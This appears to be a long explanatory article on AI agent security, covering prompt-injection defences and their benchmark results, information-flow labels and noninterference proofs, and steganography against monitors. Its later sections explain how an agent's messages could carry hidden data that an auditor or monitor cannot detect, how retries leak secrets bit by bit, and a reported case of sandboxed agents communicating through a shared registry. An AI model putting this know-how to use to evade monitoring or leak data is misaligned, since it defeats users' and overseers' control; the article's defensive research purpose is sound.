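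Before running a plan, SPA also checks the labels on every step. If a step would pass an untrusted value to a sensitive action, SPA rejects the whole plan and stops. It doesn't ask the planner to try again, because repeated revisions might eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes the check.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a modified version in which they split each task into two to five successive requests. They used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, as both planner and reader.

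| Test | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests, no label checks | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| Single requests, label checks | 0% | 29.0% |
| Successive requests, no label checks | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| Successive requests, label checks | 0.2% | 35.3% |

AgentDojo counted at least two of the attacks in the last row as successful even though SPA had rejected the plan.

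On single requests in this test, the label checks prevented only four successful attacks out of 949, all on the same banking task, but almost halved the number of ordinary tasks completed. Ordinary tasks failed because many of them look just like the attack. For example, paying an invoice that arrived by email means passing a number from an untrusted source to a sensitive action, whether or not the invoice is genuine. Girrens and Wang suggest that finer labels, or a way to mark a value as trusted after an explicit check, could recover some of these tasks.

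Hiding the stored contents from later planners reduced task completion much less, from 65.9% when they could see the contents to 62.5% when they saw only descriptions. When a request depended on a stored result that was available, the later plan retrieved it 95% of the time without label checks and 90% with them.

The test can't show how much security this part of SPA adds, though, because only 0.6% of attacks succeeded even with the contents visible. Girrens and Wang also acknowledge that their attack hardly tests instructions that stay in memory until a later request. The case for hiding the contents is based on the system's design, since a planner can't obey text it never receives.

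SPA also addresses attacks through tool descriptions. Planners normally read a description of each available tool, which an outside company may have written, so a malicious description could influence the plan before the agent opens any email. In an optional mode, SPA's planner works from the user's request alone and makes up the tools it needs. The software then looks for real tools that match. About three quarters of runs failed at the matching stage, and even without label checks the agent completed only 14% of single-request tasks.

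### Tasks whose steps are in the material

Some requests don't contain enough information to plan from. If a user tells an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the planner has to read the list to know the steps. If somebody else can write on the list, reading it means taking instructions from an untrusted source. Writing a branch for every possible item wouldn't help, because the list's contents would then determine the agent's actions. Foerster and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of strict separation.

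*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. An AgentDojo user might instead ask the agent to pay the bill in a named file, which a planner can turn into two steps without opening the file. The paper introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life that all require such changes. Every task also includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent has to follow, like a checkout page telling a customer to log in first.

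CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Without protection, GPT-4o completed 53% and Claude Sonnet 3.5 completed 60%. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but that has little value when the agent completes no tasks.

Li and colleagues chose tasks that were bound to be difficult for CaMeL, so its failure rate in everyday use presumably falls between the two benchmarks. Some of the failures may also be avoidable, because a planner can write a branch in advance for something predictable like a login page, as the screen study did for cookie banners. This wouldn't work for a to-do list whose contents could be anything.

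Other designs let the plan change. DRIFT starts with a plan and uses a language model to judge whether a departure from it fits the user's request. On the same benchmark, with three commercial models, it completed between 30% and 37% of tasks, and between 0.8% and 3.1% of attacks succeeded. That may be a sensible compromise for many users, but it gives up the guarantee, because a model is again judging actions that untrusted text may have prompted, and an attacker can try to fool it.

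*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that acting on new information is one of the main benefits of agents. For example, they learn to use a service by reading its documentation, which means following instructions written by strangers. The paper compares this with web pages that load programs from other sites. Browsers manage that risk by tracking which address each program came from and restricting what it can do. An agent often can't tell who wrote an instruction, and there is no comparable way to limit the authority it gives that instruction. For now, a user who wants the guarantee has to read the to-do list and tell the agent which items to carry out. This turns those items into a trusted request but leaves the user with part of the work.

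## Can the absence of leaks be proved?

Researchers can prove that an agent's software does not leak information, but the proof covers only the routes included in their mathematical model. A 2026 theorem covers every program in one small language for building agents. It still allows a secret to affect whether a run finishes, and it does not account for how long the run takes or what else shares the machine. It also assumes the data is labeled correctly, so a confidential file that somebody has marked public gets no protection.

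Control-flow integrity isn't enough to prevent leaks, because an email that was part of the agent's plan can still contain a secret. Ruling out such leaks first requires defining which information may affect what an outsider sees.

### Two users on one machine

Gligor's test for interference deletes one user's inputs and checks whether another user's output changes. The test comes from *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982), which applied it to groups of users and required the output to stay the same for every possible sequence of commands.

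Suppose Hana works on secret projects and Omar does not. Hana creates a file called "merger" in a shared folder that hides secret files from Omar. Omar then tries to create a file with the same name, and the system refuses because the name is taken. His request would have succeeded without Hana's command, so Hana interferes with Omar, who now knows that the file exists even though he can't open it. Separate folders would fix this, because Omar's request would succeed whether or not Hana had created her file.

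Noninterference must hold for every possible sequence of commands, so testing can't prove it, although a single counterexample disproves it. Goguen and Meseguer suggested a proof by induction, which shows that the property holds at the start and that no further command can break it.

A policy can also exempt particular commands. For Lampson's service, it could allow the program to affect its owner only through the command that sends the bill. This blocks every other route in the model but does not limit what the bill contains. Goguen and Meseguer preferred such precise exemptions to the common practice of declaring a whole subsystem trusted and letting it break the rules.

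Noninterference is easier to apply to an agent by changing the secret than by deleting commands. If the agent gets the same request twice, with a different private mailbox each time, noninterference means that an outsider could not tell which mailbox it had read.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

Because software can't try every possible mailbox while an agent is working, information-flow control attaches labels to data and blocks flows that the labels forbid. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which each item is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. Anything computed from several items is secret if any of them is secret, and untrusted if any is untrusted.

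The mathematics dates from 1976, when Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* arranged security classes in a lattice. A lattice is an ordering in which any two classes have one combined class that is just restrictive enough for both.

Labels can also list who may read an item and who could have written it, as in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. The summary's list of possible authors combines the lists for both documents, since anyone who could have written either one could have influenced the summary.

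A result inherits the labels of its inputs because it can reveal a secret without resembling it. For example, if two employees learn the total of their salaries, each can work out what the other earns. A filter looking for salaries might miss the total, but the total's label records where it came from. Any word in a language model's input may affect any word in its answer, so the safe choice is to give the answer the combined label of the whole input.

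The software then checks the labels before each action. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- An agent may send information only to people allowed to read it.
- An agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision.

The first rule limits where the agent can send data, but a hidden instruction can still steer the agent. Under the second rule alone, the agent could still send secrets to outsiders, but only when trusted input led it to.

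### The branch a program does not take

A program can reveal a secret by doing nothing. Suppose a colleague promises to call you if a deal falls through. If you get no call, you learn that the deal went ahead.

Software that updates labels as a program runs can miss this kind of message. It relabels a value only when the program changes it, but the program may leave a value unchanged because of a secret. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, trace the classic example to J. S. Fenton and credit Denning with restating it in ordinary programming terms.

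One remedy is to examine both branches before the program runs. Denning and Denning's 1977 paper *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* presented a check simple enough to build into most compilers, the tools that prepare programs to run. They named Lampson's confinement problem as an important application. But an agent may write new code in the middle of a task, so less of its code can be checked in advance.

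Another remedy is to monitor the program as it runs and stop it when a branch chosen based on a secret is about to change anything labelled public. An observer can learn something from the stop itself, but nothing else leaks this way.

Garby and colleagues found two gaps in the label tracking of CaMeL, the design that separates an agent's planner from its reader. CaMeL's interpreter raised a value's label only on the branch the program took, and inserting untrusted text into a longer piece of text could remove the untrusted label. CaMeL's developers had tracked labels carefully but had not proved the tracking correct, and they had called formal proof a "crucial direction" for future work.

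### Proving less about one agent loop

Fides, the design by Costa and colleagues that hides results from the planner, has a weaker guarantee called explicit secrecy. If the agent performs the same sequence of steps on two sets of data that differ only in their secrets, the public data will still match afterwards, whatever the steps are.

The guarantee does not cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of steps. Suppose an agent reads a private calendar and books a meeting room only if its user is free. Anyone who can see the bookings then learns something about the calendar. Noninterference forbids this leak, but explicit secrecy allows it. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive, because once an agent had used a tool that might read a secret, it would essentially be barred from using any tool that might write something public.

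That's a reasonable compromise for an assistant that handles calendars, but less so when the secret is a yes/no fact, such as whether a merger is going ahead. The guarantee also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. And it covers only one particular loop of asking the model and calling tools, so an agent organised differently needs a new proof.

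### A theorem for every program in a language

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Its programs can send a prompt to a model, branch off a temporary conversation, clear a conversation's history and run code the model has just written. Every value has a label, and every operation passes labels on.

A proof verified in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, shows that every program in the language satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. The theorem doesn't depend on the model behaving well, so it holds even if a hidden instruction controls everything the model writes.

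Noninterference here covers trust as well as secrecy, so a stranger's input can't influence any result labelled trusted.

The theorem is probabilistic because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Two runs can differ even if the secret is the same, so the theorem compares the probabilities of the possible results. If an agent answers "done" 70% of the time when the secret is "yes" and 60% of the time when it is "no", it leaks a little, although no single answer proves what the secret is.

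"Termination-insensitive" means the theorem ignores differences that could result from a run not finishing. A run may not finish because it goes on forever or because the software stops it for breaking a rule. In this example, an agent gives one of two public answers or doesn't finish.

| Public result | Secret is yes | Secret is no | Larger figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Done" | 60% | 70% | 70% |
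| "Delayed" | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| No result | 10% | 10% | |

The theorem allows this difference. If the unfinished runs in the "yes" column had all ended in "done", and those in the "no" column in "delayed", both columns would read 70% and 30%. In general, if μ(r) and ν(r) are the probabilities of result r under the two secrets, there must be a third set of figures ω(r) with

μ(r) ≤ ω(r) and ν(r) ≤ ω(r) for every r, and Σ ω(r) ≤ 1

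In the table, ω is the last column, which adds up to exactly 100%. If the "no" column had been 80% and 10%, the larger figures would have added up to 110%, and the theorem would rule that program out.

Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but found that this gave the wrong definition. In the table, that definition would count the difference between a 67% and a 78% chance of "done" as a leak.

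Their definition also limits how far the results can differ:

½ Σ |μ(r) − ν(r)| ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

Here d₁ and d₂ are the chances that a run doesn't finish under each secret. Both sides equal 10% in the table. If every run finishes, the right side is zero and the secret has no effect on the probabilities.

To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues imagined a second interpreter that skips any computation, returning an empty value instead, as soon as the computation's label shows it depends on something hidden from the observer. This interpreter therefore behaves identically whatever the secret is, and it finishes at least as often as the real one. Its probabilities supply the figures ω that the definition requires.

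A proof about a design can miss mistakes in the software that implements it. Garby and colleagues reduced this risk by writing the interpreter in Lean as well. They proved that this interpreter, which also runs their agents, produces results with the probabilities the theorem describes.

### The banking test

Garby and colleagues used LLMbda to write an agent called Randori. It tests and revises its plan on made-up data until the plan works, then runs it on the real account. If it instead revised the plan after errors on real data, the error messages could carry untrusted labels, which would make the new plan untrusted too.

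Randori resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking part of the AgentDojo benchmark. The runs covered 16 tasks, nine attacks and three models, with three repetitions of each combination.

Two thirds of the runs were easy to defend because the attack needed an action that the plan for the user's task would never contain. Among the other 423 runs, the two failures were repeat runs of the same case, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

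The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75% | 65% |
| Randori without exceptions for untrusted data | not tested | 54% |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 67% | 71% |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 38% | 38% |

Randori scored about the same as CaMeL with its checks off. Turning the checks on nearly halved CaMeL's score. With only 16 tasks, most of these figures have a margin of error of 20 percentage points or more. The comparison also favours Randori because it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and may make exceptions for untrusted data. Even without those exceptions, Randori scored higher than CaMeL with its checks on.

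The attack results are weaker evidence for the theorem than they look. Even without policy checks, CaMeL resisted all but five of the 622 attacks for which Garby and colleagues report a result, so the benchmark can't show how much proven checks add. The theorem matters more for leaks the benchmark doesn't test, such as information revealed by the branch a program doesn't take.

### Deliberate exceptions

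Most useful agents sometimes have to break strict rules. A payroll agent must tell each employee one figure from a confidential file, and a bill-paying agent must use an account number that somebody else wrote. Declassification lets chosen secret information out through a deliberate, recorded exception. Endorsement similarly lets the agent treat a chosen untrusted value as trusted.

A second LLMbda theorem shows that endorsement can't leak secrets, whatever untrusted data an attacker chooses and whichever parts of it the agent endorses. With the two kinds of label swapped, the theorem shows that declassification can't make untrusted data trusted. But neither result protects the label that the exception changes. In both successful attacks on Randori, the agent had endorsed the file's contents, and it blocked the same attack when it couldn't make endorsements.

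Developers can limit an exception by allowing only values from a fixed list, as Willison suggested for the reader's answers. Fides can record this restriction in the label, so a policy can accept a yes/no answer from an untrusted source but reject free text. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a run of Fides whether such an answer was a harmless exception or a leak. In LLMbda, each endorsement appears in the code, where a reviewer can find it, but the model that writes the plan may still endorse too much.

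Some designs let a model grant the exceptions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a privacy defence that checks every outgoing message from an agent that has read protected records. Their theorem states that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly approves the message. The checker is a language model, and the theorem does not establish that it will judge messages correctly, which is the hardest part of the problem.

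FlowSeal still improves on asking the agent to guard its own secrets. The agent can't skip the checker, which sees only the protected records and the proposed message. In tests by Shim and colleagues, at most 3.3% of protected items leaked, though that rate depends on the attacker.

### When everything becomes secret

The labels can keep an agent from doing useful work. An agent that reads a confidential report and then a stranger's web page has a history that is both secret and untrusted. If every later answer inherits those labels, the agent can no longer write to outsiders or make payments. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion.

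Costa and colleagues measured the downside on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. The ordinary agent in the table receives everything its tools return, while Fides hides a result from the planner if reading it would change the conversation's label.

| Part of AgentDojo | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | Fides, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
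| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Hiding results recovered some of the lost tasks in every domain except travel, where few actions required trusted data and GPT-4o often struggled to use results it couldn't see. Using OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, raised Fides's travel score to 68%. Newer models would probably do better, but they can't complete tasks the rules forbid.

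With the checks on, none of the benchmark's attacks truly succeeded against Fides. But Costa and colleagues had labelled a type of data untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Someone setting up a real agent has no list of attacks to work from and has to work out which data a stranger might control.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent read risky material in a disposable branch of its conversation. The branch starts with a copy of the main history, and only the branch takes on the new labels. It can send back an answer from a fixed set of choices, and the main conversation then continues with its old labels. A hidden instruction can still make the branch pick the wrong answer, and whoever sets up the system must decide whether to trust that answer.

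An agent that has already read the material in its main conversation can't undo the effect by reading something else, because APPA's labels only get stricter. It can request permission for one exact action from an authority, which may be a fixed rule, a person or another model. Approval doesn't relax the labels or carry over to the next action.

APPA also checks the labels that an action would produce before allowing it. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step. A check of the current labels would find nothing wrong, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet.

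Kravchenko and colleagues report that APPA completed 64% to 91% of tasks, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. They proved that a release which fails the label checks needs explicit approval for that exact action. They describe this as authorised and audited release, not general noninterference. If a model gives the approvals, an attacker can try to fool it, but only within the limits the system's owner has set for the model.

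A more ambitious idea is to find out which inputs influenced an answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests estimating how much information the answer carries about each input, removing inputs to see whether the agent's behaviour changes, or studying the model's internal workings. An agent that had read a secret file could then still give a public answer, provided the file hadn't influenced it.

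The paper presents these as research directions and offers no system to test. An estimate would also replace a guarantee with a probability, since removing a file might change nothing in a hundred trials and still affect the answer in the case an attacker has prepared. Costa and colleagues describe a safer variant from earlier research, in which the model writes its answer again from only the inputs that seemed to matter. The new answer can't copy anything from the files left out, but the choice of files may itself depend on a secret.

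### Refusals, clocks and shared machines

Termination-insensitive noninterference allows a secret to decide whether a run finishes. An observer who sees only whether it finished learns at most one bit, and most systems of this kind allow that leak. But somebody who can run the agent repeatedly can learn up to one bit each time, so leaking a 256-bit key would take at least 256 runs.

In CaMeL, an ordinary program outside the label-tracking software restarted failed runs, and Garby and colleagues showed that repeated restarts could leak a whole secret one bit at a time. In LLMbda, the retry loop is part of the program, so the labels carry over from one attempt to the next. The theorem would still not cover a timer that starts a new run every hour, so the system's owner would have to limit the number of restarts.

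These models also do not represent time. Costa and colleagues explicitly exclude timing and the length of network packets, and Kravchenko and colleagues exclude timing channels. An agent that takes longer to process a long confidential file than a short one can therefore satisfy all of these guarantees and still reveal something about the file's length to a person waiting for its reply.

Operating-system researchers reached the same limit with seL4, a small kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to the hardware. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's code, under 10,000 lines, does what its specification requires. In 2013 Toby Murray and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for it. This means that if the owner divides the machine into partitions and runs them on a fixed schedule, programs can't pass information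 between partitions except where the policy allows. The proof covers storage channels in the kernel but not timing channels.

Heiser had argued that operating systems should isolate programs in time, and he worked with Qian Ge and others to add this protection to seL4. They gave each partition its own copy of the kernel and its own part of the larger caches, which are fast memory that programs normally share. They also cleared the smaller caches at each switch between partitions and made every switch take the same time. This closed many timing channels with modest overhead, but on some processors software could not clear everything. A full guarantee therefore depends on processor makers.

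The seL4 proof covers a small program that its owner can install on a known machine. An agent also depends on services that other people run. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident at OpenAI in which agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a shared software registry. Each sandbox restricted direct connections, but the agents could all write to the registry. A proof about one sandbox would not have revealed this channel unless the proof's model of the system included the registry.

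LLMbda's theorem has the same kind of limit. Garby and colleagues model an agent's tools and data sources as part of the program, and list this as a limitation. Whoever writes the tools must label the data correctly and put a check before every sensitive action. Garby and colleagues also model the language model as a source of random answers, each depending only on the conversation so far. The proof doesn't limit what the model's provider does with that conversation, so Lampson's transitivity rule still applies to the provider.

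## Can an observer tell that a message carries hidden data?

An observer can often detect hidden data when the sender is careless or sends a lot of it. But if messages carrying hidden data have exactly the same probability distribution as ordinary messages, nobody can detect the data from the messages alone. This is very hard to achieve with photographs, because nobody knows the exact probability distribution of what a camera records. It is easier with text from a language model, because the model computes the probabilities of its own words.

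Label checks can stop an agent from writing to the wrong person, but every useful agent sends some messages that its user or its software has approved, and those messages may carry hidden data. Steganography means hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one, and steganalysis means detecting that someone has done so.

### Two prisoners and a warden

The standard version of the problem comes from *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984). Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages but reads every one, and will separate them permanently if a message looks like it hides a secret. A passive warden only reads the messages, while an active warden may also alter them.

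Encryption alone doesn't help the prisoners, because an encrypted message shows the warden that they have something to hide. For an AI agent, Alice is the agent or whoever has taken control of it, Bob is the recipient, and the warden is the user's monitoring software.

Simmons's prisoners also fear that the warden will forge messages, so the warden lets them attach a code that proves who wrote each one. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons explains that if the code gives r bits of protection against forgery, the prisoners can use some of those bits for hidden data and keep the rest as protection. With 20 bits, a forger has about one chance in a million of guessing a valid code. Using eight of them for hidden data raises that chance to one in 4,096 but leaves the visible message unchanged. Under reasonable conditions, detecting this channel can be as hard as breaking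 the cipher behind the code.

### Measuring the difference

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, turned the warden's task into a statistical test. The warden sees a message and has to decide which of two sources produced it. Let P(x) be the probability that an ordinary message is x, and Q(x) the probability that a message with hidden data is x. Cachin measures security by the relative entropy between the two:

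D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over all possible messages. If the two sources have identical probabilities, the relative entropy is zero and Cachin calls the hiding method perfectly secure.

Suppose ordinary messages end with "Thanks" half the time and "Regards" the other half, while in messages with hidden data the split is 56 to 44, with no other difference. The relative entropy between the two distributions is about 0.01 bits.

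The warden can raise a false alarm about an ordinary message or miss one with hidden data. If these mistakes have probabilities α and β, and the relative entropy is e, Cachin's bound is

α log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α) / β] ≤ e

For a warden who never raises a false alarm, α is zero and the bound becomes

β ≥ 2⁻ᵉ

With e = 0.01, a warden who raises no false alarms has at least a 0.993 chance of missing a message with hidden data, and so catches fewer than one in a hundred such messages. Accepting some false alarms barely helps, since a warden who wrongly accuses 5% of ordinary messages can catch at most 8% of those with hidden data.

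These limits hold for every detector, including an AI monitor much better than today's, because processing a message cannot increase the relative entropy.

Cachin warned that the bound is only as good as the description of an ordinary message. A message encrypted with a one-time pad, a key of random bits as long as the message, looks exactly like random bits. By his definition, this encryption is perfectly secure if the prisoners normally send each other random bits, but no real warden would let them do that.

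Even a small change can reveal that a message carries hidden data. Cachin describes a scheme that changes a single bit in a message of any length and keeps the hidden content perfectly secret. The warden can still detect it every time, because the change always breaks a rule that ordinary messages obey, which makes the relative entropy infinite.

### Watching for longer

If Alice hides data in every message and the messages are independent, their relative entropies add up. The table starts from a relative entropy of 0.01 bits per message and gives the lowest miss rate the bound allows for an observer who raises no false alarms.

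| Messages observed | Total relative entropy | Lowest possible chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 bits | 99.3% |
| 10 | 0.1 bits | 93% |
| 100 | 1 bit | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 0.1% |

A real warden may do worse than this. But if the warden tolerates a small, fixed rate of false alarms, the best test's miss rate eventually falls at this exponential speed. In the example, 1,000 ordinary messages contain "Thanks" about 500 times, give or take 16, while 1,000 messages with hidden data contain it about 560 times. The warden can learn almost nothing from one message but can detect the hidden data from a thousand. Wang and Moulin (2008), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, likewise note that a warden's error can tend to zero when the relative entropy is small but not zero.

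A cautious sender therefore has to hide less in each message as time goes on. Andrew Ker of Oxford University conjectured in 2005 that the limit follows a square-root law, and he proved a first version a year later. As *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) states it, the amount one can hide securely grows only with the square root of the space available, so a hundred times more cover material allows only ten times more hidden data.

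To see why, suppose Alice spreads m hidden bits at random over the n pixels of a picture. The average disturbance per pixel is proportional to m/n, and the relative entropy per pixel is proportional to the square of that. Over the whole picture, the total is proportional to

n × (m/n)² = m²/n

This stays constant if m grows in proportion to √n. According to Ker's theorem, if m grows faster than √n, a detector can be as accurate as desired once the picture is large enough, and if m grows more slowly, every detector becomes almost useless as the picture grows.

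If 1,000 hidden bits are safe in a picture of one million pixels, 10,000 are safe in a picture of 100 million, so the safe rate falls from one bit per 1,000 pixels to one per 10,000. The same scaling applies to a series of messages. A sender who can safely hide 10 bits in 100 messages would need about 65,500 messages to hide a 256-bit key.

In Shannon's theory, a sender can use a channel at a fixed rate forever. Under the square-root law, the safe rate falls towards zero, although the total amount of hidden data keeps growing. Moskowitz and Kang's slowing channel behaved the same way, and it too could leak a short secret.

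Ker first proved the law for artificial pictures made of independent random bits, which real photographs are not. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, proved it for a model in which each pixel depends on the one before. Ker, Pevný, Kodovský and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, tested three hiding methods against four detectors on real pictures and found close agreement with the law.

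Eleven years later, Vlasov (2019) repeated the exercise in *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, using newer methods and two large sets of images, and the law still appeared to hold. Vlasov also found support for a version of the law for modern hiding methods in which the safe amount grows slightly faster, with √n log n. Under that version, going from one million pixels to 100 million would allow about 13 times as much hidden data, instead of ten times.

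The sender and receiver also have to agree in advance on where the message will be hidden. Ker showed that the law holds only if their secret key grows at least in proportion to the length of the hidden message. With a shorter key, the warden can detect the message more reliably.

### What steganalysis catches

Many real senders are not cautious. According to Vlasov, the simplest way of hiding data in an uncompressed picture is highly detectable, even though a person looking at the picture notices nothing. Researchers normally assume that the observer knows the hiding method and lacks only the key, so they can train a classifier on pictures with and without hidden data.

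Such a classifier only helps if someone runs it. In July 2018 a General Electric employee emailed himself a picture of a sunset that contained 40 Excel and MATLAB files. The company's intrusion-detection system let it through, but US authorities brought him before a court the following April. A detector built for the purpose would probably have caught the picture easily, because 40 files is a lot to hide in one image.

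An agent's owner can keep everything the agent has ever sent, which is an advantage over a mail filter that sees only one picture. But weak evidence from many messages is hard to combine, because the sender can choose how to spread the hidden data among them. According to Ker, how to pool such evidence well was still an unsolved practical problem in 2010.

Longer observation also helps least when the secret is small. Schroeder de Witt worries about a sender who needs to leak only the answer to one yes/no question. Such a sender may finish before the warden has collected anything to compare.

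### Senders that know the probabilities

The square-root law applies to senders who don't know exactly what ordinary messages look like. A sender who knew the exact probabilities of ordinary messages could make messages with hidden data follow them. The relative entropy would then be zero however many messages are sent, and the amount of hidden data could grow in proportion to the amount sent.

Filler and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build a perfectly secure system for complex digital media such as photographs, since neither the sender nor the warden knows the true probabilities. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, treats all practical methods for digital media as imperfect for the same reason. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) describes the law as a rule of thumb for imperfect systems.

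A generative model may fall outside the law because it produces the messages itself. At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The sender needs to know only these probabilities, not how people write. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) explains that the goal is then to produce text that nobody can distinguish from the model's normal random sampling.

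The unpredictability of the text limits how much such a sender can hide. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) shows that the average number of hidden bits cannot exceed the entropy of the visible text. If an agent's typical reply has 300 bits of entropy, one reply could in principle carry a 256-bit key. A hundred such replies could carry up to 30,000 bits, a hundred times as much as one, whereas the square-root law would allow only ten times as much.

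Two conditions limit how far this applies to real agents. The sender has to control how the software chooses the model's words, and an instruction slipped into an email doesn't give them that control. The warden also has to expect text from that model. If the user's contacts are used to letters the user writes personally, fluent machine prose may itself arouse suspicion.

Whether the square-root law applies also depends on the type of attachment. It applies when an agent hides data in a photograph somebody took, but it may not apply when the agent generates the picture, because the agent could then know the probability of each possible picture.

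### A proof that hiding is possible

Cachin's perfect security holds even against a warden with unlimited computing power. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) requires security only against a warden with limited computing time, as every real warden has. With this weaker requirement, the sender no longer needs to know any probabilities and only has to be able to draw samples of ordinary messages.

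Their warden may study as many ordinary messages as it likes. It then receives messages from a source that either hides data or doesn't, and it may even choose what data the source should hide. At the end it guesses which kind of source it has. Its advantage is

| Pr[it reports hidden data when there is some] − Pr[it reports hidden data when there is none] |

The system is secure if this difference becomes negligible as the secret key gets longer. This must hold for every warden whose running time is polynomial in the key's length, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of that length.

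Hopper and colleagues proved that a system for hiding data securely exists if and only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on their existence. A secure hiding system implies a one-way function because the same system can be used to encrypt data, and secure encryption of this kind requires a one-way function.

The proof also assumes that Alice and Bob share a secret key, and that ordinary messages are unpredictable enough that every possible next piece has a probability below one half. Finally, it assumes that Alice has a perfect sampler, which can produce an ordinary continuation of the conversation, then return to the same point and independently produce another.

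Hopper and colleagues called the sampler the weakest point of their constructions. A person writing the messages cannot forget the first attempt, so a second attempt would not be independent of it, and a real warden could exploit this. A language model fits the assumption of independent samples much better, because software can run it again from the same point as often as needed.

The theorem shows that data can be hidden but doesn't show how easily. Ker noted that one general method takes a lot of work and could carry only a very small payload. But Schroeder de Witt points to later research suggesting that capable agents may not need a shared secret key if their messages have enough entropy.

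### The assumption after October 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that many results in computer science had relied on. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of yes/no values satisfies a long list of short conditions. The hypothesis was that any method must take time that grows exponentially with the number of values, n. Lance Fortnow explains the new algorithm in a post on the blog Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Its main cost is

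2 to the power O(n log log n / √(log n))

That is less than exponential but far more than polynomial, and the 2002 proof covers only wardens that run in polynomial time. The refutation therefore does not give such a warden a way to reverse one-way functions.

A proof that P = NP would refute the assumption that one-way functions exist. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow wrote on 4 November that the P = NP question was still unsolved. He also expected that no version of the new algorithm would beat the programs people already use for such problems. The existence of one-way functions thus remains, as in 2002, a widely used assumption that nobody has proved or refuted.

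Some candidates look weaker than before. In late October, researchers in Bochum published a subexponential algorithm for computing discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, a problem that underlies much current cryptography. The Czech site Root.cz covered it in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* (kjfriedo).

*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under Smart's prompting, presents a similar result for another family of problems. The result depends on a theorem from the new preprints, and the paper explicitly disclaims any practical attack. A hiding system built on one of these problems might need replacing, but the 2002 theorem would still hold because it requires only that some one-way function exists.

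### The same messages, with and without a leak

A more recent result requires no cryptographic assumption. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) consider an assistant on a user's device that can read private emails and health records. The assistant delegates routine jobs to a cloud agent that doesn't need those records. An auditor reads every message that leaves the device.

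Pandey and colleagues give this auditor unusually good information. It knows how an honest assistant would behave, how the cloud agent responds, which attacks to suspect, and the exact probabilities of the messages being sent. It does not know which private record each message came from.

A leak can stay hidden because the auditor can know exactly how common each message and each private fact is without knowing whether certain messages tend to accompany certain facts. Similarly, if you know that half the people in a town own dogs and half wear hats, you still don't know whether the dog owners are the ones in hats.

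In the study's exact example, the assistant sends each incident report to one of 16 teams. Each report also contains a private yes/no fact that the receiver doesn't need. The table compares two possible assistants.

| | Honest assistant | Leaking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reports sent to the right team | 100% | 100% |
| Probabilities of every combination of team, message and response | the same | the same |
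| Information the message gives about the whole record | 4 bits | 5 bits |
| Information it gives about the private fact, once the team is known | 0 bits | 1 bit |

An auditor can't tell these two apart, even knowing the correct team for every report. Collecting more messages doesn't help either, as long as each report is independent of the others.

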